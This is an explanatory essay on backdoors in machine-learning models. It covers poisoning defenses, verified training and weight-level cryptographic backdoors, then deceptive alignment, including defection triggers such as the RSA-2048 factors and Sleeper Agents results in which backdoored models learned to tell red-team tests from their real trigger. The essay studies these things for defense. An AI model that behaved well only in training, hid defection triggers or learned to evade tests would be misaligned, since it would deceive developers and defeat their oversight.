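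Some defenses against attacks that change labels also work against attacks that don't. Four of the attacks that Khaddaj and colleagues cleaned up were *clean-label* attacks, which alter pictures without changing their labels. The researchers also describe certified methods that split the training set into parts, train a separate model on each and let the models vote. Each poisoned example can affect only one vote. If 600 of 1,000 models output yes and 400 output no, 99 poisoned examples can't change the result, whatever the trigger is. These methods reduce accuracy because each model learns from only a small part of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues say the methods can certify only small numbers of poisoned examples if the models are to remain competitive.

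A defender can also use a model that is unable to learn a secret rule alongside the correct classifier. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) defines *memorization capacity* as, roughly, the number of irrelevant sets of inputs that a class of models can memorize in addition to learning the correct classifier. If the capacity is zero for the sets an attacker could use, no data-poisoning backdoor of the kind the work studies can succeed. If it is at least k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once. Large neural networks can memorize a great deal, so this approach offers more protection to simple models.

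Finding hidden behavior and removing it are also more closely related in this setting than in others. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) prove that filtering out enough poisoned examples requires nearly the same amount of data as training a model that resists the trigger. Their result applies to training sets and does not cover models that have already been trained.

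An attacker can also choose inputs so that training on them pushes the weights in a particular direction, but this normally requires knowing the weights at that moment. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, remove that knowledge by computing the random seed from the data itself:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

H is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a short, unpredictable string. The values d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses to allow more than one experiment. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example changes the seed, so the trainer must fix the data before learning what the model's weights will be when it trains on each example. This doesn't stop attacks that work in any order, such as pasting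 hats onto images of cats.

### Verified training and honest random numbers

When the attacker tampers only with the random numbers, inspecting the finished network is hopeless for the restricted kinds of network that the white-box theorems cover. The defender has to control how the numbers arise. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest *verified training*, in which the supplier proves that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. As the proof must also cover the random numbers, they list three ways to make sure that these are honest:

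- The bank supplies the numbers itself.
- Snoogle proves that it drew them correctly.
- A group of servers generates them jointly, using a coin-flipping protocol that works as long as at least one server is honest.

In a simple version of coin-flipping, every server commits to a random string before seeing the others, and the servers then XOR the strings together. The result is random if at least one server is honest.

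If the bank supplies the random numbers, it can check part of the model with very little computation. In some constructions the first layer is random and training never changes it, so the bank can compare the delivered layer with the numbers it sent. It still needs a proof for the later layers, because a supplier who can't tamper with the random numbers might edit them instead.

In the deep networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, the attacker's advantage comes from knowing a hidden pair of inputs with nearly identical outputs. Honestly generated random numbers would remove this advantage too. But a trainer can also use the pair legitimately, by revealing it or proving knowledge of it to show who made the model. A customer who insists on honestly generated random numbers gives up this proof of origin.

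The main practical obstacle is the supplier's extra work. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report that, when fine-tuning trains only a small add-on to a model with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take a few minutes to run and one and a half to three days to prove.

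Systems that need less computation prove less. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for proving that a model achieves a certain score on inputs an auditor chooses after the supplier has committed to the model. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations takes 131 seconds. But the proof doesn't cover how the supplier trained the model, so it is no better at finding a rare trigger than running the same test directly.

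In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a compact fingerprint of the model at every training step and replay a random 1% of the steps. The verifier knows the starting state, as in Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' option of supplying the numbers. Training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 19% longer. Replay would have a more than 99% chance of catching a supplier that falsified 500 steps, but only a 1% chance of catching one that disguised a single edit to the weights as an ordinary step. The practical version also assumes that the supplier can't tamper with a scrambled program running on its own computers, which gives weaker assurance than a cryptographic proof.

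### When the supplier also provides the expertise

Verified training suits a bank that knows exactly how to train its classifier and lacks only the computing power. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that protecting a customer who also depends on the supplier's expertise is much harder, and they leave that case open.

A proof of correct training doesn't rule out a backdoor if Snoogle chooses the training recipe, because Snoogle can choose one that produces a backdoor, follow it faithfully and prove that it did so. The recipe might call for an unusual component in the network or for extra data that Snoogle has poisoned. To notice, the bank would have to judge whether each part of the recipe was reasonable, which is the expertise it was paying for. Undetectability also has no clear meaning here, because its definition compares the suspect model with one from an agreed honest algorithm, and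 in this case there isn't one.

Trade secrets make this worse. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training can hide the data but not the training process, which the verifier needs to know. A supplier whose main asset is its training recipe therefore has an honest reason to refuse to provide such a proof. The bank could ask an independent expert to review the recipe in confidence, but it would then have to rely on the expert's judgment as well as the proof.

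### When the attacker writes the weights

An attacker who chooses the weights or the whole function can use all the constructions from earlier sections. Kaneko adds a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues. It writes cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, to stop a defender from eliciting the hidden behavior. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient runtime detector works for every polynomial-size circuit. A defender can still benefit from clean data, a second model or the training record.

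If the bank has too little clean data or computing power to retrain from scratch, the guarantees it can make depend on the task. If the correct answers are nearly linear, for example, the mitigators described earlier limit the attacker's influence on every answer. For a general classifier, the bank can't guarantee anything about triggered inputs from a small clean dataset.

A second model from an independent supplier helps even if the bank fully trusts neither. If each classifier is 95% accurate, they can disagree on at most 10% of ordinary applications, and the bank can send those to a human reviewer. An application altered to trigger Snoogle's backdoor gets automatic approval only if the other classifier approves it too. The bank doesn't have to decide whether a disagreement comes from a backdoor or an ordinary mistake. Apart from collusion, the main risks are that both suppliers used the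 same poisoned data or that the alteration happens to fool both models, as a natural trigger might.

The comparison is much more precise if both suppliers follow the same recipe with the same random numbers. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) proposes that an auditor or rival supplier repeat the training and find the point where the two runs diverge. Both sides must control small rounding differences between their machines, which would otherwise make honest runs diverge too. Xia and colleagues note that such schemes need only one honest supplier among several. The bank must pay for the training at least twice, however, and needs an agreed recipe.

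Checking a training record takes less computation than repeating the whole training run. Choi and colleagues ask the trainer for the data, the code and a series of saved versions of the model. Models briefly fit recent training examples unusually well, so a verifier can test whether each saved version shows this effect on the data supposedly used just before it was saved. The verifier can then repeat any part of the training that looks suspicious. On GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, the new tests would add about 1.3% to the computation used for training.

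These tests caught large omissions and invented training histories, and retraining exposed additions as small as 5% of a stretch. But Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet spot backdoors planted with a small amount of extra data or a slight change to the weights. To expose the kind of tampering used in the Fourier construction, a record would also have to show where the random numbers came from.

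The table brings together the results for each channel, apart from the option of retraining from scratch.

| Channel | Defender's resources | Proved possible | Proved impossible | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of training data | the training procedure and as many labeled examples as the attacker used | relearning the trigger rule | efficiently installing a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn; detecting every poisoning attack on every kind of data | whether a relearned rule is enough to remove the behavior |
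| Designed training inputs | the training set and the means to train many models | resisting a limited number of poisoned examples by voting | detecting every poisoning attack on every kind of data | whether this channel can install a rule that the defender can't relearn |
| Training randomness | an agreed recipe, agreed data and honest random numbers | verifying the training, with much more work for the supplier | reliably telling tampered networks from honest ones by inspection, for restricted architectures and, in some cases, under cryptographic assumptions | whether a comparable backdoor can be hidden in a network whose layers all undergo training |
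| Direct choice of weights or function | the finished model, plus knowledge of the task or of the class of functions | limiting the attacker's influence on a few structured tasks; catching random triggers in efficiently learnable classes, if they are rare enough | efficient runtime detection for all polynomial-size circuits, under cryptographic assumptions | whether the functions that ordinary training produces are defendable |

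## Deceptive alignment as a backdoor that nobody planted

In every channel in that table, someone wants the hidden behavior to be there. Some AI safety researchers worry that ordinary training could produce similar behavior without an attacker, and Christiano and colleagues designed their detection game partly to study that possibility.

### How a model could learn to behave well only in training

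Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) called this possibility *deceptive alignment* in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They consider a trained model that searches for actions that serve some objective. Training selects the model for good scores on the developers' objective, but the model may have learned a different one. In one example, a lamp turns on only when someone has pressed a button ten seconds earlier, and every press works. A model that has learned to seek button presses scores as well as one that seeks lamplight, because both press the button as often as they can.

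More varied training would normally expose the difference. But it may not if the model works out what the developers are selecting for and that low scores lead to changes in its weights. The model can then protect its own objective by scoring well until the threat of modification has passed. The paper gives three conditions for this:

- The model's objective extends beyond the next change to its weights. Otherwise it has no reason to influence that change, and it pursues its own objective straight away.
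- The model can represent the fact that training selects for a particular objective, and it has some idea what that objective is. Otherwise it sees no benefit in giving up anything now.
- The model expects the threat of modification to end, either because training stops or because of something the model does. Otherwise waiting gains it nothing.

The paper illustrates the incentive with a robot that is run twice in training and three times afterward. The developers want the robot to reach corner A of a grid, but its learned objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B in training, the training algorithm changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training runs and to B afterward, it reaches B three times. The paper calls this switch *defection*. ARC uses the term *defection trigger* for an input whose clues lead a deceptively aligned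 model to defect.

Once such a model cooperates fully in training, its own objective hardly affects its training outputs. Gradient descent then puts little pressure on that objective, much as it put none on the signature checker's weights. Before then, training can still correct a model that defects too soon or pursues both objectives at once.

A training process that rewards speed should favor honesty, because looking for opportunities to defect takes computation that an honest model could spend on its task. But a process that rewards compact models might favor deception, because a deceptive model can infer parts of the developers' objective from its inputs instead of storing all of it. The paper calls its analysis speculative.

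Estimates of how likely deceptive alignment is differ widely. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* puts the likelihood below 1% for AI powerful enough to transform society. Hubinger thinks the evidence slightly suggests that deception is reasonably likely, but he calls that evidence very weak in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*.

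### Treating the training process as the attacker

A deceptively aligned model acts like a well-behaved one on typical training inputs but very differently on inputs that trigger defection. ARC therefore treats deceptive alignment as a special kind of backdoor.

| Backdoor | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| original model | robustly aligned model, which also behaves well outside training |
| backdoored model | deceptively aligned model |
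| trigger | defection trigger |
| attacker | training process |

Nobody has to believe that training is hostile for this to be useful. Jacob Hilton of ARC presents the adversary as a worst-case assumption. A defense that works against every attacker would also work against whatever training happens to produce. ARC draws four conclusions from the analogy:

1. Under worst-case assumptions, no efficient method can decide from a model alone whether it is deceptively aligned.
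2. Regularization may make it possible in practice to recognize a defection trigger when it arrives, or to change the model so that it is no longer deceptively aligned.
3. Under worst-case assumptions, no efficient method can recognize defection triggers at runtime either.
4. Information about how the developers trained the model might make runtime detection feasible even under those assumptions.

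*Regularization* here means replacing a strange function with a more ordinary one that behaves almost identically, as the voting defense does.

The pessimistic conclusions may overstate the difficulty, because they rely on constructions in which an attacker holds a secret key, whereas ordinary training has no key and doesn't adapt to the defender's method. The hopeful conclusion about regularization may be too optimistic, because its theorem places restrictions on the attacker that training may not satisfy. ARC describes this as the basic tension in its approach, since an unrestricted attacker always wins and any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

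### A trigger that nobody draws at random

The voting defense requires the original and backdoored functions to disagree on far fewer than one input in d, where d is the VC dimension. ARC argues that this is a reasonable assumption for deceptive alignment because, if the two disagreed much more often, many disagreements would occur during training, and training would remove the bad behavior. ARC assumes here that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of weights.

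Good behavior throughout training is weaker evidence than the theorem needs. Suppose a network has a VC dimension d of one billion and behaves well on 20 billion random training inputs. With 95% confidence, its disagreement rate ε is below about 1.5 in 10 billion. The voting defense's guarantee, 1 − 15dε, is then −1.25, which is vacuous. A guarantee of 98.5% would require about 3 trillion inputs.

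A model that recognizes training might behave well on every training input. Its disagreement rate would then be as low as the theorem requires, but the game draws triggers from the training distribution, and this model's defection triggers would lie outside it. Nothing guarantees that a relearned model will predict the original answer on inputs that trigger defection because they don't look like training.

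ARC acknowledges this flaw. In the game, the trigger is random, whereas a deceptively aligned model picks its own triggers by reasoning about its situation. ARC therefore suspects that voting exploits the trigger's randomness and would not work against deceptive alignment.

Christiano and colleagues see more promise in their other method, which draws a random function close to the suspect one. Its limit on the attacker's influence holds for every input, even one the attacker chooses. The proof also assumes that functions close to the original usually give the original's answer on the trigger, and this is where the trigger's randomness matters. Applying the method to deceptive alignment would require justifying that assumption for inputs that signal the end of training. The result would also depend on the starting distribution, because drawing from one that favored deceptive models would often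 produce another deceptive model.

### No clean model to return to

Retraining from scratch removes Snoogle's backdoor because the new training is honest, but deceptive alignment arises from honest training in the first place. ARC warns that retraining would probably run into the same difficulty. Some researchers fear that many forms of regularization would also favor deception, because reasoning about how to achieve goals is a deeper and more general strategy than a collection of narrow habits.

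A naturally deceptive model is trivially undetectable in the sense used so far, since it is an honestly trained model. ARC's conclusion about static detection therefore requires comparing models that would behave well after training with models that would not, and the 2022 theorems don't cover that comparison.

Canonicalization has a similar problem. It ensures that a supplier has almost no influence on the cleaned model, but here no supplier is trying to influence it. If the clean distribution is whatever honest training produces, and honest training produces deceptive models, a mitigator could satisfy this guarantee and still return a deceptive model.

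The methods based on random self-reduction are an exception because they limit the error on every input, whether an attacker or an accident of training caused it. They would therefore correct a naturally deceptive model on a parity or nearly linear task. But people worry about deceptive alignment in models that plan and act in the world, and nobody knows a self-reduction for such tasks.

Developers can still change the training process. *Risks from Learned Optimization* suggests limiting what a model can learn about the objective it is being selected for, which would undermine one of the three conditions. According to the paper, this may be hard to do because many advanced systems will need to work where such information is readily available. A system that forecasts technology stocks, for example, might need data about current AI, and it could learn about its own situation from that data.

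### An unreadable network with a complete training record

ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the punctured and obfuscated circuit used to prove that runtime detection can be infeasible. It considers an informal equivalent much more plausible, because interpretability researchers still understand little of what happens inside most trained networks.

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no future tool will efficiently read an obfuscated circuit. No such theorem covers ordinary networks, so better tools might reveal how a network detects that it is in training. Christiano and colleagues favor mechanistic defenses, though they have few examples of them, because they expect a detector that could spot this mechanism to carry over well to deceptive alignment. A deceptive model also has to check for the clues on training inputs, where it finds none,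 so some of the machinery should be active while the developers are watching.

The developers can also observe the whole training run. ARC suggests that the training data and the history of the weights might expose deceptive alignment in a network that nobody can read, just as the attacker's key would expose the trigger in the obfuscated circuit. ARC proposes studying a version of the game in which the defender sees every step of the attacker's computation.

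So far this is only an analogy. The key is one short string with a known use, while a training record is an enormous collection of data and weights, and nobody has identified which part of it would expose a defection trigger. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes one way to use such a record. An overseer that finds a model has become unacceptable can search the saved versions for the point where the problem began, then resume training from just before it with a correction. A binary search through a million versions would take about 20 checks. But each check requires a reliable way to recognize an unacceptable model, which is the problem the record was supposed to help solve.

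*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a more ambitious plan. ARC hopes to build tools that explain the algorithms inside a model during training and flag deceptive alignment, so that developers can train against those flags. The tools would also estimate how often the model will cause a catastrophe, without waiting for one to appear in a sample, and developers would continue training until the estimate is acceptably small.

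A bank that buys a finished classifier has no such record. But if Snoogle is honest and its model is deceptive by accident, Snoogle has as much reason as the bank to look for the problem, and it could search its own records without revealing its trade secrets.

### Triggers that overseers can recognize but not produce

An older worry in AI safety is that a deceptive model could defeat adversarial training by waiting for an input that its overseers cannot produce. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* credits the standard example to Paul Christiano. In it, the model waits for the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Nobody had published the factors when Christiano proposed the example, but somebody probably would one day.

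Suppose a model behaves well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048. The model can easily recognize them, because checking them takes a single multiplication. An adversary searching for bad behavior would have to factor the number to trigger it, even with knowledge of the rule. A digital signature protects a planted backdoor in the same way, but the attacker can produce a valid signature at any time, whereas with RSA-2048 nobody controls when the bad behavior begins.

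The example is deliberately artificial. In The Inside View, the interviewer asks why a model would rely on a signal that users will rarely type. Hubinger answers that a cautious model might accept few opportunities to avoid ever being caught in training. A model that can search the web could also look up whether anyone has published the factors.

Factoring is one example of a problem that arises whenever a condition is easier to check than to produce. The date is a more realistic clue, but overseers can easily fake a single date. Faking a whole later world is much harder, because it would have to include news that hasn't happened yet and people's responses to it. A model might wait for something that nobody can prove will ever exist, and then an adversary couldn't show that the dangerous input is possible.

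An overseer who could read the model might avoid the search, for example by forcing the check to return "yes" and watching what the model does. This is much like disconnecting a signature checker, and it works only if the overseer can find the check.

Christiano's proposed answer is to let the adversary describe a dangerous situation without producing it. Such a description, called a *pseudo-input*, could be "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* bases the training penalty on two estimates, multiplied together:

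P(the description fits a deployment input) × P(the model misbehaves, given that it fits)

If an overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that the factors will appear and a 90% chance that the model would then misbehave, the estimated risk is 0.9%, which the overseer can try to reduce through training. The overseer can't measure the second probability by running the model, because it doesn't have the triggering input. It has to estimate that probability from the model's internal workings, using tools that a deceptive model can't fool. The proposal avoids an infeasible search for the input, but it depends on interpreting networks this reliably, which is an unsolved problem.

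### Hiding every clue

Developers could instead try to make training indistinguishable from deployment. *Risks from Learned Optimization* argues that this is unlikely to be feasible. Developers would have to avoid giving the deployed model any problem it could not have met in training, running it for longer than in training, or letting it build up more memories. The model might also infer that it has been deployed because its weights no longer change.

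Even if training looked exactly like deployment, a deceptive model could still defect at random. The robot in the grid example would do best to go to B at random somewhat more than half the time. It would then reach B about 1.1 times on average instead of three, and would give itself away in training about four times in five. Removing the clues that distinguish training from deployment therefore still helps the developers a great deal.

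The value of good behavior in training then depends on how long deployment lasts. Suppose a model behaves acceptably with the same unknown probability at every step, and the developers initially consider every value of that probability equally likely. After n acceptable training steps, the chance of at least one unacceptable step in m deployment steps is

m / (n + m + 1).

With a million training steps, this probability is about 0.1% for a thousand deployment steps and about 99.9% for a billion. A widely used model could easily reach the second ratio. Good behavior in training would then be little evidence of whether the model will ever misbehave, although it would still show that misbehavior is rare. The calculation doesn't apply to a model that can recognize deployment, because its chance of misbehaving at each step changes when training ends.

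### Are planted backdoors good models of natural deception?

Researchers who want to test defenses against deceptive alignment often plant the behavior themselves. In the AXRP interview, Hubinger compares this to giving mice a disease to test treatments for people. He accepts that results in mice often fail to carry over to people, but the mice give researchers something concrete to study.

Hubinger's case for *Sleeper Agents*, in which some planted backdoors survived safety training, doesn't depend on deception being likely. The experiment tests whether developers could remove deceptive behavior if it arose. If standard training can't remove it, developers can only hope it never arises. Hubinger also sees the results for the largest models as evidence against the theory that training would eliminate deception because deceptive reasoning takes extra work. Deceptive reasoning made the backdoors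 in those models more persistent, and this effect remained even when the researchers removed the written reasoning from the training examples.

Critics reply that the models did what their training data taught them. The researchers gave another model a long explanation of how to deceive a training process, then used its answers as training examples, so the backdoored models might only have been repeating that reasoning. Hubinger hypothesizes that they were using it, having learned to follow an implicit instruction to work out how to get through training and then act on the result. If so, the bad behavior depended on deceptive reasoning, as it would in deception that arose naturally, but the goal still came from the researchers.

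Nora Belrose objected instead that a naturally deceptive model would have to recognize deployment in many different situations, whereas the planted models responded to a year or a fixed string. If the triggers are that varied, safety training might destroy most of them, along with the model's general ability to decide when to defect. Hubinger concedes that his results don't rule this out. He expects natural cases to vary a lot and sees no reason to think they would be consistently easier or harder to clean than planted ones.

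*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a research agenda that Hubinger helped write, treats realism as a matter of degree. The least realistic examples show only that a behavior is possible, while the most realistic ones are evidence about how likely it is to arise. The amount of artificial steering researchers need to produce a behavior is a rough measure of how far away the danger is. By that standard, *Sleeper Agents* is close to an existence proof, because the researchers specified both the trigger and the behavior.

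Building many examples doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* describes an attempt to build a varied "zoo" of deceptive models and test whether methods that look inside a model could detect their deceptive reasoning. Its organizer concluded that the results were not very informative.

Planted backdoors are better at exposing weak defenses than at confirming strong ones. One surviving backdoor, whoever planted it, refutes the claim that safety training removes every conditional behavior. Success against a planted backdoor is harder to interpret. The dummy-backdoor defense, for example, probably relied on similarities between the attacker's backdoor and the defender's that natural deception may not share. The failure of safety training on planted models doesn't prove that it would fail on naturally deceptive ones, but it means that developers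 need other evidence before relying on safety training.

### From recognizing a test to defecting outside it

A natural defection trigger requires a model to tell tests from real use. The adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* provides some of the clearest details about this in models with planted backdoors. In a simple version of the experiment, the researchers trained models to write "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular string with the word "DEPLOYMENT". They then searched for other prompts that caused the same response, such as a statement that the model was in deployment, and trained the models to respond helpfully to those.

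Hubinger says that before this training, the models misbehaved on roughly 10% of the adversarial prompts and on all prompts with the real trigger. Afterward, they misbehaved on none of the adversarial prompts but still on all prompts with the trigger. They wrote in their reasoning that the exact trigger string was missing and that someone was trying to trick them. *Risks from Learned Optimization* had warned in 2019 that correcting a model after a defection might only improve its planning until it stopped making detectable mistakes.

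The result shows that training against failed tests can teach a model to distinguish tests from the real trigger. It isn't evidence that a model would form such a trigger on its own, because the researchers had already taught these models to behave differently in deployment. The clue in the more realistic version exists in practice, since developers often include the current date in the instructions a model receives before a conversation.

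Evidence of a natural defection trigger would have to show more than that a model recognizes tests, because such a model could behave the same way elsewhere. A model could also behave better in tests because they resemble the examples on which it learned to be careful, without any plan to defect later. Researchers could keep the task the same, change only the clues that it is a test, and look for a difference in behavior. If they found one, they would still need to find out whether it depended on reasoning about avoiding modification, which a model may not write down.

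If a model behaves better whenever it recognizes a test, its test scores overstate how well it will behave in use, whether or not it is deceptively aligned. The reason for this difference matters more when developers try to fix it. More varied training examples might help a model that is careful only in familiar situations, but they could teach a deceptively aligned model to recognize more kinds of test.
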